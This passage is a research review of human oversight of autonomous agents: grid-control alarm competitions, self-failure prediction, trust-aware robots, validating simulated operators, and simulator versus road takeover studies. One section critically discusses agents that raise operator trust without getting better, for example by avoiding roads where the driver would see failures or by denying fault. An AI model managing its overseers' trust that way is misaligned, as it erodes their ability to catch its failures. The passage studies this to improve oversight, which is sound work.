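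This result suggests that better agents may not be easier to supervise. A more capable agent handles the obvious problems itself, and the remaining failures are harder to predict.

### An operator made of numbers

A formula stood in for the human operator, and the alarms had no effect on the grid. The competition therefore measured how well agents predict their own failures. It provides no evidence that a person could have prevented a blackout in 35 minutes, or that people trust an agent more when it limits how often it calls them.

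The formula also leaves out the effect of alarms on trust, which Marot and colleagues consider important. In their account, a relevant warning strengthens the relationship between operator and agent, and a needless one weakens it. In the formula, every alarm uses one unit of attention, whether or not it was justified. A real operator would probably be more willing to answer an agent whose last three calls were all useful.

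The method can still work for faster tasks if a designer replaces the numbers. In the earlier example, the operator needs 6 seconds to reorient and 20 seconds to fix a problem, so a call made less than 26 seconds before failure comes too late for a full repair. The intruder needs only about 100 seconds to reach the airport, so the useful window runs from roughly 26 to 100 seconds before failure. The designer would have to set the cap and the recovery rate from experiments on how many calls people answer well, and five drones should presumably share one budget, since they call the same person.

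### From alarms to alerts

The 2022 edition concentrated on a grid with much more wind and solar power, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the competitions and their winners. The 2023 edition used a grid of 118 substations and changed what a warning meant. Agents now had to say in advance which lines they couldn't afford to lose. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default rewards, which apply when the opponent disconnects a line:

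| What happens in the next hour | Alert was on | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |

These numbers set a threshold for sending an alert. If $p$ is the chance that losing the line leads to a blackout within the hour, an alert is worthwhile when

$$2p - (1-p) > -10p + (1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p > 1/7$. The agent should send an alert when the risk is above about 14 percent, even though most alerts near that threshold will turn out to be needless. A designer who thinks operators would stop listening can raise the penalty for a needless alert. Changing it from −1 to −4 moves the threshold to $5/17$, or about 29 percent.

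An alert earns or loses points only if the opponent then disconnects the line it refers to. An agent could leave a dozen alerts on all day and lose no points if the opponent disconnected none of those lines, although a real operator would have to look at every alert.

RTE (2023) weighted the final score 60 percent for operation, 25 percent for alerts and 15 percent for the use of renewable energy. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, gives totals of 64.96 for its own agent and 64.11 for the runner-up. The runner-up was slightly better at operation and clearly better on renewables, but scored 48.97 for alerts, against 61.13 for Artelys. With the runner-up's alert score, Artelys would have finished second.

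### Where an agent's confidence can come from

An agent can call at the right time only if it has some measure of how likely it is to fail. One measure is disagreement between models. A designer trains several networks from different random starting points and has each estimate the chance that a drone will intercept the intruder. If the estimates run from 88 to 92 percent, the drone carries on, and if they run from 40 to 90 percent, it calls the operator. But the networks share training data and inputs. The airport drones' inputs can't represent a second intruder, so if one appeared, five networks could agree and all be wrong.

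Look-ahead simulation, which the 2021 winner used, tests the agent's plan in a model of the world instead of relying on agreement. The agent calls the operator if the plan fails in the model. A baseline agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line that the opponent might attack and sends alerts for the worst cases. But an agent can simulate only events that someone thought to include, and only as accurately as the model allows. When the organisers tested the Artelys agent on a more realistic simulator, its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74. That score left out alerts, so it doesn't show whether the agent's warnings also got worse.

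A third approach is to train a separate network to predict failure. The 2021 runner-up added one that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, and allowed an alarm when the estimate passed 70 percent. This improved its alarm score by a few points in the team's own tests. Such a network needs many examples of failure, which a good agent rarely produces. It may also miss new kinds of failure, and further training of the agent can make the old examples misleading. Bad data can also cause the network to make errors. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) warns that tiny changes in the input can cause errors in learned models, and that real grids often have missing or wrong measurements.

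The agent's consistency can also be a guide. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents built on 15 language models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share $\hat{p}$ of its runs, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

Five successes in five attempts give a consistency score of 1, and four give only 0.36. Five failures also give 1, so the score measures whether an agent is predictable but not whether it is right. Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, released in mid-2026. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

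If a drone's policy always gives the same output for the same input, repeating a run would reveal nothing. The designer would have to vary the inputs slightly, for example by moving the intruder a few metres, and see whether the drone still turned the same way. Even then, the drone may turn the same wrong way every time in an unfamiliar situation.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. The newer models were better calibrated: their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which tasks it will fail. Deciding when to call the operator depends on being able to tell, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Discrimination tended to improve in the customer-service tasks but not in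 the general ones, where some of the most recent models did worse. The agents also gave these ratings after finishing the work, but an operator needs the warning while there is still time to act.

Some checks don't rely on the agent's confidence. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a language-model agent that studies whether new equipment can safely connect to a power grid. The agent is meant to refer a case to a person when the power-flow calculation fails, an input is missing, or a number in its answer has no traceable source. A plausible wrong answer could pass all three checks. Still, such rules may be the best protection in unfamiliar situations, because the designer can write them without knowing how the agent will fail. If the airport radar detects two intruders, a one-line rule can trigger a call to the operator, whatever the drones' networks estimate.

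Control rooms do not yet have agents that decide when to call the operator. GridOptions, a decision-support tool for grid operators, leaves people in full control, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) lists uncertainty estimates among the things still missing.

### Letting trust affect the decision

The best moment to call also depends on the operator. An operator who distrusts the agent may be about to interrupt anyway, and one who trusts it too much may not be watching. Several research groups have therefore given the agent a running estimate of the operator's trust, using models like those that track trust between questions.

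*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) extended the grocery-shelf experiment on asking for help by giving the supervisor a second task. Eleven students supervised the robot while keeping a mouse cursor inside a moving ball. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time when its path was clear and 75 percent when something was in the way. The students interrupted it in 9.5 percent of cases, compared with 17.3 percent in the earlier study, which had no second task.

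The students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each of 60 trials. The fitted model updates trust $T$ after each trial by

$$T_{t+1} = 0.92\,T_t + b$$

with some random noise. The number $b$ depends on what happened. When an obstacle was in the way, it was 0.78 after a success, −0.43 after a failure and 0.52 after a request for help. An interruption gave −0.12.

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair trust, but by their numbers it does so only when trust is below a balance point of $0.52 / 0.08 = 6.5$. A request raises trust from 4 to $0.92 \times 4 + 0.52 = 4.2$, but lowers it from 8 to 7.88. For requests when the path is clear, the constant term $b$ is only 0.26 and the balance point is 3.25, so a robot that keeps asking for help with easy objects loses the trust of most people.

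The robot then used the model to plan five trials ahead. It always picked up easy objects by itself. For hard ones, it asked for help if estimated trust was low or if the person was doing badly at the ball task, which suggested that they were already watching the robot. It estimated trust from the person's interruptions and performance at the ball task, without questioning them.

Five new participants worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help, in random order. The median score was 65.75 with the planning robot and 57 with the other, and participants interrupted the planning robot 16 times and the other 23 times. With five people, this is only a promising sign. The comparison also can't show that the trust estimate helped, because a robot that asked for help with some of the hard objects without estimating trust might have done just as well.

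*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) uses estimated trust to set a robot's level of autonomy, which is the probability that it follows its own plan when that plan conflicts with the person's. Sixteen students each led two robots in a simulated rescue after an earthquake. Only the robots could detect a gas leak that might explode, so they sometimes had good reason to refuse an order.

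The robots inferred trust from the messages the person sent. During practice, the software learned how each person's messages varied with trust. If someone asked "What are you doing?" more often when they trusted a robot less, a later burst of such questions lowered the estimate of their trust, though it might also have meant that they were worried about the building. When trust was low, the robots could give way more often, explain themselves or ask for confirmation.

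The study compared the adaptive robots with robots whose autonomy stayed at the level of trust the person had reported after practice. Teams with adaptive robots avoided an explosion in almost every run, significantly more often than with the fixed robots, and people sent significantly fewer commands. The teams took about as long to finish in both conditions. But the adaptive robots both changed their autonomy and tried to repair trust, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The game also favoured disobedience because the robots had information that the person lacked, and a robot that is confidently wrong would do more damage with the same freedom.

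In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) made trust part of the planner's goal. Their simulated self-driving car had to visit three junctions in order. The driver's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, had to stay at 2 or above, and on arrival there had to be at least an even chance that it was 6 or higher. A model based on data from 100 people online predicted how each encounter with a pedestrian, obstacle or oncoming truck would affect trust and whether the driver would take over. The planner chose the route most likely to meet all the requirements.

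Twenty-one people each took four drives, two on planned routes and two on the shortest routes. The drives met the requirements 85 percent of the time on planned routes and 77.5 percent on the shortest ones. Average trust was 4.60 on planned routes and 4.39 on the shortest ones. Yu and colleagues give no significance test for either difference, and both are small enough to be due to chance. They also noticed that trust didn't always rise when people watched the car handle the same incident repeatedly, and that it was hard to restore once it had stayed low for a while.

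### Raising trust without deserving it

An agent that manages trust may raise it without getting any better at its job. The grocery robot can raise trust by asking for help, though it is no more skilled afterwards. Yu and colleagues' car had the same autopilot on every route, and its planner would aim for high trust at the end of the drive even if the autopilot were poor. It could do that by avoiding roads where the driver would see the autopilot struggle. Li and Zhang's list of ways to repair trust includes conveying uncertainty, but also denial, in which the robot acknowledges an error but says it wasn't at fault.

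The objection doesn't rule out every attempt to raise trust. An operator who keeps interrupting a robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time is wasting attention, and a truthful explanation could help. Raising trust becomes a problem when high trust is itself the goal. An agent aiming for calibrated trust would sometimes have to lower the operator's trust, for example by warning that it often fails when an obstacle is in the way.

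Yu and colleagues' method could accommodate this. A planner that can require trust to stay above 2 can also require it to stay below 4 on roads with trucks, if the car handles trucks badly. The designer would need an accurate measure of how well the car handles them, from tests that the planner can't influence. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even reliability scores can give a false sense of security if developers optimise the score without fixing the underlying failures.

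An even safer approach would be to use estimated trust only to decide when and how to call the operator, and to judge the calls by what happens next. The grid competitions judge calls this way, awarding points only when an agent's warnings match what happens on the grid, however trustworthy the agent appears.

None of the three studies with people tested whether trust management made participants worse at catching failures. Mangalindan and Srivastava count fewer interruptions as an improvement, but only failed attempts lost points, so interrupting just before a failure was the right decision. A better test would include planted failures and compare how well people tell good actions from bad ones with and without trust management. If people interrupt less with trust management but also miss more of the planted failures, it has made them trust the agent too much.

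People may also want a way to take control that doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of their trust. All 16 of Li and Zhang's participants preferred the adaptive robots, but two said a manual override would still be necessary.

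## Checking simulated operators against real people

Much of the evidence on handover comes from simulated operators, which are models that stand in for a person. Some are very simple. In Flip-Team, for example, the simulated operator took control with a set probability at each step.

Researchers use simulated operators mainly to save time and money. In a 40-round cyber-defence game in *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), people took six to eight minutes on average, while automated defenders took less than a tenth of a second. Simulated operators can also crash without hurting anyone, and researchers can repeat the same failure a thousand times without expectation affecting the response. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) add in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* that simulation gives researchers much more control over traits such as personality, which they can't assign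 to real participants.

Researchers simulate people much more often than they check those simulations against real people. According to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), few researchers had directly compared how simulated and human users behave in interactive settings.

### Ways to imitate an operator

Cloned policies, such as the cloned cooks in Overcooked, imitate recordings of people and need no theory of how people think. But recordings of normal work contain few emergencies, so a clone has little data on the situations where a takeover matters most.

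A cognitive model copies the steps by which people remember and choose. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022), a survey, describes a common type called instance-based learning. The model stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result, and recalls recent experiences more easily than old ones. To judge an option, it combines the results it recalls. In the simplest case, this is an average weighted by the chance $P_i$ of recalling each result $x_i$:

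$$V = \sum_i P_i x_i$$

Suppose the model has stored an old interception by a drone (worth 1) and a recent miss (worth 0). If it retrieves the miss with probability 0.7, it assigns the drone a value of 0.3, although the drone succeeded half the time.

A rule-based trust model is simpler. It tracks trust with an equation like Guo and Yang's and uses another rule to turn the trust level into actions.

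The newest approach gives a language model a role and a personality and has it write what such a person would say or do. Nguyen and colleagues call models meant to reproduce human responses this way "human digital twins". A twin can represent a type of person, such as a trusting medic, or a particular individual.

### Drivers and cyber defenders

A model can fail even in situations it learned from. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained a published driver model on each of 3,279 lane changes that people had made on a motorway, then tested it in the same conditions. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7 percent of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

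The researchers recommend first checking whether such a model chooses the same kind of manoeuvre as a person, and then checking, separately for each manoeuvre, whether human drivers would accept its timing and distances. For the airport drones, a researcher would check that the simulated operator redirects the right drone before comparing takeover times, so that a fast takeover of the wrong drone doesn't count in its favour.

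Cognitive models have done better in cyber-defence games. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* describes an instance-based model that played the attacker for four rounds of 25 trials and came to prefer the same targets as human players. Earlier models played the defender. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) lists one predicting that a defender's experience of threats and tolerance for them would affect how accurately the defender detects an attack. But a model can match people's overall choice of targets and still react differently to a setback.

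The study by Aref and colleagues shows why reactions need a separate check. In each round, a defender chose one of six points in a cloud system to protect, and a learned attacker chose one to attack. Eighty software and IT workers played the defender, and half also saw forecasts based on the attacker's behaviour. Two automated defenders played the same game. One was a standard learned agent, and the other used cognitive hierarchy theory, in which a player works out the best reply to an opponent who reasons less deeply.

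The defenders' scores were similar. People protected 85.9 percent of the data by value with the forecasts and 85.3 percent without them, which was not a significant difference. The scoring allows only small differences, because the attacker can take at most one point per round. People were slightly ahead of the automated defenders in the first ten rounds, behind in the next ten and ahead again in the last twenty, so comparing only some of the rounds could favour either side.

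Their behaviour differed more clearly:

| Chance of protecting the same point again | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| People with forecasts | 36% | 13% |
| People without forecasts | 27% | 8% |
| Random choice | 17% | 17% |

The automated defenders showed no similar pattern. An attacker that had practised only against them could not have learned that people avoid a point after losing it, so a simulated test could make human defenders look safer than they are.

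However, the automated defenders were meant to play well, not to imitate people. They also chose at random in about 30 percent of rounds as part of their learning, which would blur any such pattern. A better test would be to fit a cognitive model to some of the players and compare it with the rest.

### A trust model that people partly confirmed

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) tested a trust-aware agent on simulated people and then on real ones. In its reconnaissance task, a person searches a series of sites that may contain a threat. At each site, the agent recommends either using an armoured robot, which takes about 15 seconds to deploy, or entering without it, which is faster but reduces health if there is a threat. People differ in how much they value health relative to speed. An adaptive agent learns these priorities from the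 person's choices and adopts them.

The simulated person's trust $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and follows a version of Guo and Yang's model. The chance of accepting a recommendation is

$$P(\text{accept}) = t + (1 - t)\,p$$

where $p$ is the chance that the person would have chosen the same action anyway. Someone with trust of 0.4 who would have agreed half the time accepts with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$.

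Bhat and colleagues used data from participants in an earlier experiment to set the values that control how trust changes. In the simulation, an agent with the wrong priorities lost trust when threats were common but not when they were rare. The adaptive agent kept people's trust at both levels of threat.

Twenty-four students then carried out three missions of 40 sites each, with threats at 23 of the sites. They worked with a different agent each time, and the researchers varied the order:

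| Average result | Agent learns nothing | Agent learns the person's priorities but keeps its own | Agent adopts the person's priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations accepted, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The agents differed significantly on every measure except performance. The simulation therefore correctly predicted that adapting would preserve trust when threats are common. The acceptance rule also gives plausible numbers. With trust of 0.42 and $p = 0.5$, it predicts 28.4 acceptances, close to the real 28.2. With trust of 0.65 and the same $p$, it predicts 33, below the real 35.6, but $p$ should be higher for an agent that shares the person's priorities, and a value of 0.69 would close the gap. This is only a rough check because nobody measured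 $p$ directly.

The experiment with human participants tested only part of what the simulation predicted. No mission had few threats, so the claim that priorities matter little when risk is low has only been tested on simulated people. The mission clock also stopped while participants rated their trust after each site, which gave them a regular break from time pressure. Because the model doesn't include reaction times, its success in modeling trust isn't evidence about takeovers.

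### What "empirically validated" can mean

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, describes a rule-based model as "empirically-validated", but no people took part in the validation. The model simulates teams of people and robots, and each simulated person has a trust score from 0 to 100. Kalluri varied eight factors, such as the robots' reliability and warmth, measured how strongly each correlated with simulated trust, and compared the results with correlations from Hancock and colleagues' meta-analysis of human studies.

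Four of the eight simulated correlations fell within the meta-analysis's confidence intervals. The factors also ranked in a similar order in the simulation and the meta-analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.833. But Kalluri had used the same meta-analysis to set how quickly trust rises and falls in the model, so the test wasn't independent. Many different models could produce eight similar correlations, including models in which trust changes at the wrong moments.

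The simulation clearly missed one benchmark, producing a ratio of trust lost to trust gained of 0.31 instead of 1.50. Kalluri interprets this as a finding about when the benchmark applies. It could just as well be a fault in the model, and only data from people could settle the question.

The model's most striking result is that people trusted the least reliable robots most. This seems to come mainly from the starting values:

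| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 63 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 |

Kalluri warns of dangerous over-trust in the unreliable robots, but the simulated people began with high trust in them. A fair comparison would start every team at the same level of trust. Each step of the simulation also represents about a minute, which is too coarse to model a handover that lasts a few seconds.

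### Language models in the operator's place

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could talk like the players in the ASIST rescue missions. They ran five models with three kinds of prompt, 20 times each, and compared the conversations with the log of one human mission. All the models sounded too positive. Two of the three prompts contained chat from that same human mission, which made the test easier.

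Some experiments probably won't work on digital twins of human operators at all. A twin has no emotions, body or senses, so it probably won't react as a person does to a robot's appearance or to a breach of trust that feels personal. Many twins also represent the order of events but not how long they take. This is a serious limitation for handover research, where the length of a delay can decide the outcome. If a language model takes three seconds to write "I have control", that is not evidence of how long a person would take.

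In *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025) had language models move around a map and rescue victims, rather than only converse. After 20 simulated missions, the models answered questions like those put to human ASIST teams. They rated their teams lower than people rated theirs on all six measures. The gaps were largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust. The small gap in trust is weaker evidence of a match than it appears, because the researchers had set trust high in ten of the missions and low in the other ten.

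The models were therefore too positive in one study and too negative in the other, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer can't correct the error.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of personality effects. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations in which the language model GPT-4o played both an AI agent and a person with high or low extraversion and agreeableness. (The design they describe, ten conversations for each of 100 combinations, would give only 1,000.) Then 290 people took the human role in the same scenarios. Two scenarios were negotiations over salary and starting date, and in three others the agent had a reason to hide something. The researchers also varied the agent, for example its "transparency", meaning whether the other side could see its reasoning.

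In the simulated negotiations, personality mattered most. Extraverted candidates were warmer, and agreeable ones won fewer points. With real people, the agent's transparency had the strongest effects in all five scenarios. In a sales scenario, a language model rated the transparent agent as less truthful in simulation but more truthful with people. The people themselves thought the transparent agent was less truthful.

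The weak effect of personality among real people is uncertain. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, so the study could hardly detect that trait's effect, whereas the simulated people were extreme by design. Cohen and colleagues also give no significance tests for individual effects. The changed effect of transparency is more worrying for designers, because they choose how much of an agent's reasoning to display. However, the study did not test time pressure, since the conversations ran to as many as 20 turns and nobody had to act within seconds.

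Simulations often seem to exaggerate effects. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychological experiments in which language models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, but at two to three times the size found in people. A designer who relied on such a simulation might choose the right display but greatly overestimate how much it would help.

### How an easy partner flatters an agent

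A simulated person can also make the agent look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent serving them succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent of the time with simulated customers.

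The simulated customers tended to give complete information at once and rarely complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent for people, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent for people. An operator with ten seconds left would probably be even briefer than a human customer. An agent that had practised only with long, polite messages might not understand a command like "three, go back".

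Better language models may not make simulated operators more realistic. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues also tried telling a model how real customers behave. Some of its behavior became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of language model is another source of error. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Simulated customers were also a worse substitute for some groups, including speakers of Indian English, than for others.

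Imitating a particular person is harder still. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested language-model twins, built from people's answers to more than 500 questions, on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only 0.20 on average, and were only modestly more accurate than those of a language model given no information about the individual. A twin like this would be a poor basis for estimating how much a particular operator trusts a drone.

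### A checking procedure

Before relying on a simulated operator, a team could check it in six steps:

1. Decide what the model is for and how large an error would matter.
2. Fit it to one group of participants and keep a separate group for the test. Holding back some runs by the same people isn't enough, because the model may have learned their personal habits.
3. Give simulated and real operators the same episodes, with the same planted failures and time budgets.
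4. Compare them on the measures in the table below.
5. Compare two groups of real people in the same way, to see how much people differ from each other.
6. Repeat the check when the agent, the display or the type of operator changes.

| Measure | What to compare | What goes wrong if the model is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | The whole distribution, including calls that nobody answered | The time budget is too short |
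| Overrides | How often operators step in, separately for each situation | The team overestimates how many failures people catch |
| Response to failure | What operators do in the minutes after an agent fails | The model misses over-reliance or needless overrides |
| Trust over time | Ratings at the same fixed points, and how much people vary | The agent calls for help at the wrong moments |
| Ranking of agents | The order of the agents by team results | The team chooses the wrong agent |

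Overrides need separate counts for each situation because a bad model of operators can still match their total. Suppose the agent does well in 80 episodes and fails in 20. Real operators step in during 16 of the failures and 4 of the good episodes. Simulated operators step in during 4 of the failures and 16 of the good episodes. Both groups override 20 times, but the real operators catch 80 percent of the failures and the simulated operators catch 20 percent.

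Checking whether simulated people rank agents correctly requires at least two agents, and preferably several. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people test a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds. Their own human study used only one agent, so it couldn't show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. In Overcooked, agents trained with clones of human players had a smaller advantage with real partners than with simulated ones.

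The spread between people sets a realistic standard, since no model can match everyone. A simple measure is

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{\text{difference between the model and people}}{\text{difference between two groups of people}}$$

A relative gap near 1 means that the model differs from people about as much as people differ from each other. On the scale used by Zhou and colleagues, where a perfect match is 100, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. These scores are 7.3 and 24 points short of a perfect match, and dividing the second shortfall by the first gives a relative gap of about 3.3.

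This measure can be too lenient in small studies because two groups of five operators may differ greatly by chance, which makes even a poor model look acceptable. The groups should be as large as the budget allows, and the researcher should repeat the comparison with many random splits of the same people.

### The same median but many more missed takeovers

Comparing only typical takeover times can hide a dangerous error. Suppose simulated and real operators both have a median takeover time of 4 seconds, and both sets of times are log-normal, meaning their logarithms are normally distributed. This gives a long tail of slow responses, as in many real takeover studies. The standard deviation of the logarithms, $\sigma$, is 0.2 for the simulated operators and 0.5 for the real ones.

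With a time budget of $B$ seconds, the share of missed takeovers is

$$P(\text{miss}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(B/4)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal curve below a given value. For a budget of 7 seconds, $\ln(7/4)$ is 0.56. Dividing by 0.2 gives 2.80 and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.12:

| | Simulated operators | Real operators |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
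| Average takeover time | 4.1 s | 4.5 s |
| Middle two-thirds of times | about 3.3 to 4.9 s | about 2.4 to 6.6 s |
| Missed takeovers with a 7-second budget | 0.3% | 13% |
| Budget needed to miss only 1% | 6.4 s | 12.8 s |

The model predicts about 3 missed takeovers in 1,000, but people miss about 130. The average times differ by less than half a second, which could easily go unnoticed in a small study. To keep missed takeovers to 1 percent, the designer needs twice the time budget that the model predicts.

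A simulated operator can easily vary less than real operators do. A model fitted to the average participant leaves out the differences between people. If the participants are all alert students in a short session, the model also leaves out operators who are tired or on the telephone.

Even a small test can expose an error this large. If 20 people each make one takeover with a 7-second budget, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one will miss it. If people missed at the model's rate, the chance would be 5 percent. Proving that a system is safe takes far more data. A researcher would need about 300 independent takeovers without a miss to be 95 percent confident that people miss fewer than 1 percent of them.

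### What simulated operators can be used for

The evidence supports using simulated operators to find faults in software, practise rare combinations of events and choose which conditions to test with people. A simulated operator who asks for control of two drones at once can reveal that the program gives back the wrong one, even if the operator's personality is unrealistic. Simulated partners are also useful for training agents, as CECP showed, provided that people test the trained agents.

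Simulated operators can also help reject designs. If a handover rule fails with a simulated operator who always answers within four seconds, it will probably fail with slower people too. This reasoning works only when the simulated operator is more capable than people in the way that matters. Real operators sometimes find ways around a problem that a simple model can't, so a promising design deserves a short human test before the team drops it.

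A model whose settings come from people doing a similar task can reasonably be used to predict how trust will change. The reconnaissance study supports this for one kind of agent and a high level of threat. The evidence for using a language model with an invented personality is much weaker, especially for predicting what a particular operator will do.

No study here justifies using simulated operators alone to set a time budget, estimate how many failures people will catch, or approve a system for use. Those decisions depend on how often people respond slowly or miss failures, and none of these comparisons measured how well simulated operators reproduce that behavior in a takeover. For now, designers have to measure it in real people.

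## Checking simulator behaviour against behaviour on the job

A simulator study with real people can still mislead if they act differently than they would at work. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, distinguish two kinds of simulator validity. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the real task, such as the same takeover time. It has relative validity if a change in conditions has an effect in the same direction, or of similar relative size, in both places.

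Suppose drivers in a simulator take over in 4 seconds with their hands free and in 5 seconds when holding a phone, and on the road they need 5 and 6 seconds. Holding a phone adds a second in both settings, so a designer could use the simulator to compare phones with other distractions. But a time budget based on the simulator times would be a second too short.

### Simulators, test tracks and roads

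Most takeover experiments have used simulators, as Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track*. Eriksson and colleagues compared 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 who drove a Tesla on English motorways with its Autopilot switched on. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a screen and a recorded voice asked the driver to take control or to give it back. Drivers were free to wait until they felt it was safe:

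| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to take control | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest time to take control | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Median time to give control to the car | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

The simulator therefore lacked absolute validity. Eriksson and colleagues think people were faster on the road mainly because they felt more at risk. But the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touch screen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, turn the wheel or push a lever. The Tesla drivers also had extra training and more experience with driver assistance.

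Eriksson and colleagues argue that the simulator did have relative validity, because times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. They calculated this by sorting each group's times from fastest to slowest and pairing them by rank. Two lists sorted this way nearly always correlate strongly, because both rise from start to finish. The result shows that both groups had many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but it doesn't show that a change in conditions would affect both groups alike.

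The medians allow a rough check of relative validity. In the simulator, taking control took 0.36 seconds longer than giving it up, while on the road it took 0.10 seconds less. These differences are small and the controls may explain them, but they do not support relative validity.

A test-track study found almost the opposite pattern. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 Volvo employees play a game on a tablet while a hidden driver steered from the back seat, as in the Gothenburg study. The car then signalled them to take over, and they had to steer between traffic cones. They took over in 2.91 seconds on average after 4.5 minutes of automation and in 3.53 seconds after 14 minutes. Much of the difference came from four people who released the takeover buttons too early after the longer period and had to press them again.

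The overall average of 3.22 seconds was very close to the 3.20 seconds that Zhang and colleagues' combined results predict for the same amount of notice, though another meta-analysis predicts 3.75. In several simulator studies, drivers steered around an obstacle later after automation than after driving manually, but drivers on the track steered slightly earlier after automation. They started with 3.4 seconds left before the cones after short automation and 3.2 after long automation, compared with 3.0 when they had been driving manually throughout.

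Differences other than the track may explain the result. The track drivers got the request 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view, while drivers in the simulator studies got it just as the obstacle appeared. The track drivers had also practised with the cones, and they drove at 60 to 70 kilometres per hour instead of more than 100. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the track from that of the timing.

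Simulator times seem roughly right for takeovers that the car announces, though perhaps a second or so too long. They should be close enough for a designer's first estimate of the time budget. Neither study tested a failure that the car didn't announce.

### What a real car doesn't restore

Moving a study from a simulator to a road adds real motion and some danger. Many other features of the job are still missing:

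- Researchers have to keep the danger low. A safety driver sat beside every Tesla driver, ready to prompt them or to press an emergency stop button.
- Nobody has time to get bored when a request comes every 30 to 45 seconds.
- The Tesla sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Uber's test drivers could drive for up to 4.5 hours before they had to take a break.
- Participants rarely have a professional's experience. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report in which professional test drivers responded to failures in 0.84 seconds on average, over 272 events on public roads. In the studies they had reviewed, other drivers took 2.96 seconds to answer a request before a critical event.
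- Failures come far more often in a study than at work, which keeps participants alert.

The Google figure shows that not all of these differences make performance worse on the job. A paid test driver who is watching the road can be much faster than a volunteer who is playing a game, though it is difficult to keep the driver watching.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

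The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, including a closed course with motorised dummies in place of pedestrians. She had since supervised the car on this route 73 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that it was handing over control, and she took over within 3 seconds. A takeover study that ended there would have recorded an ordinary response.

The second time, the car made no announcement until it was too late:

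| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
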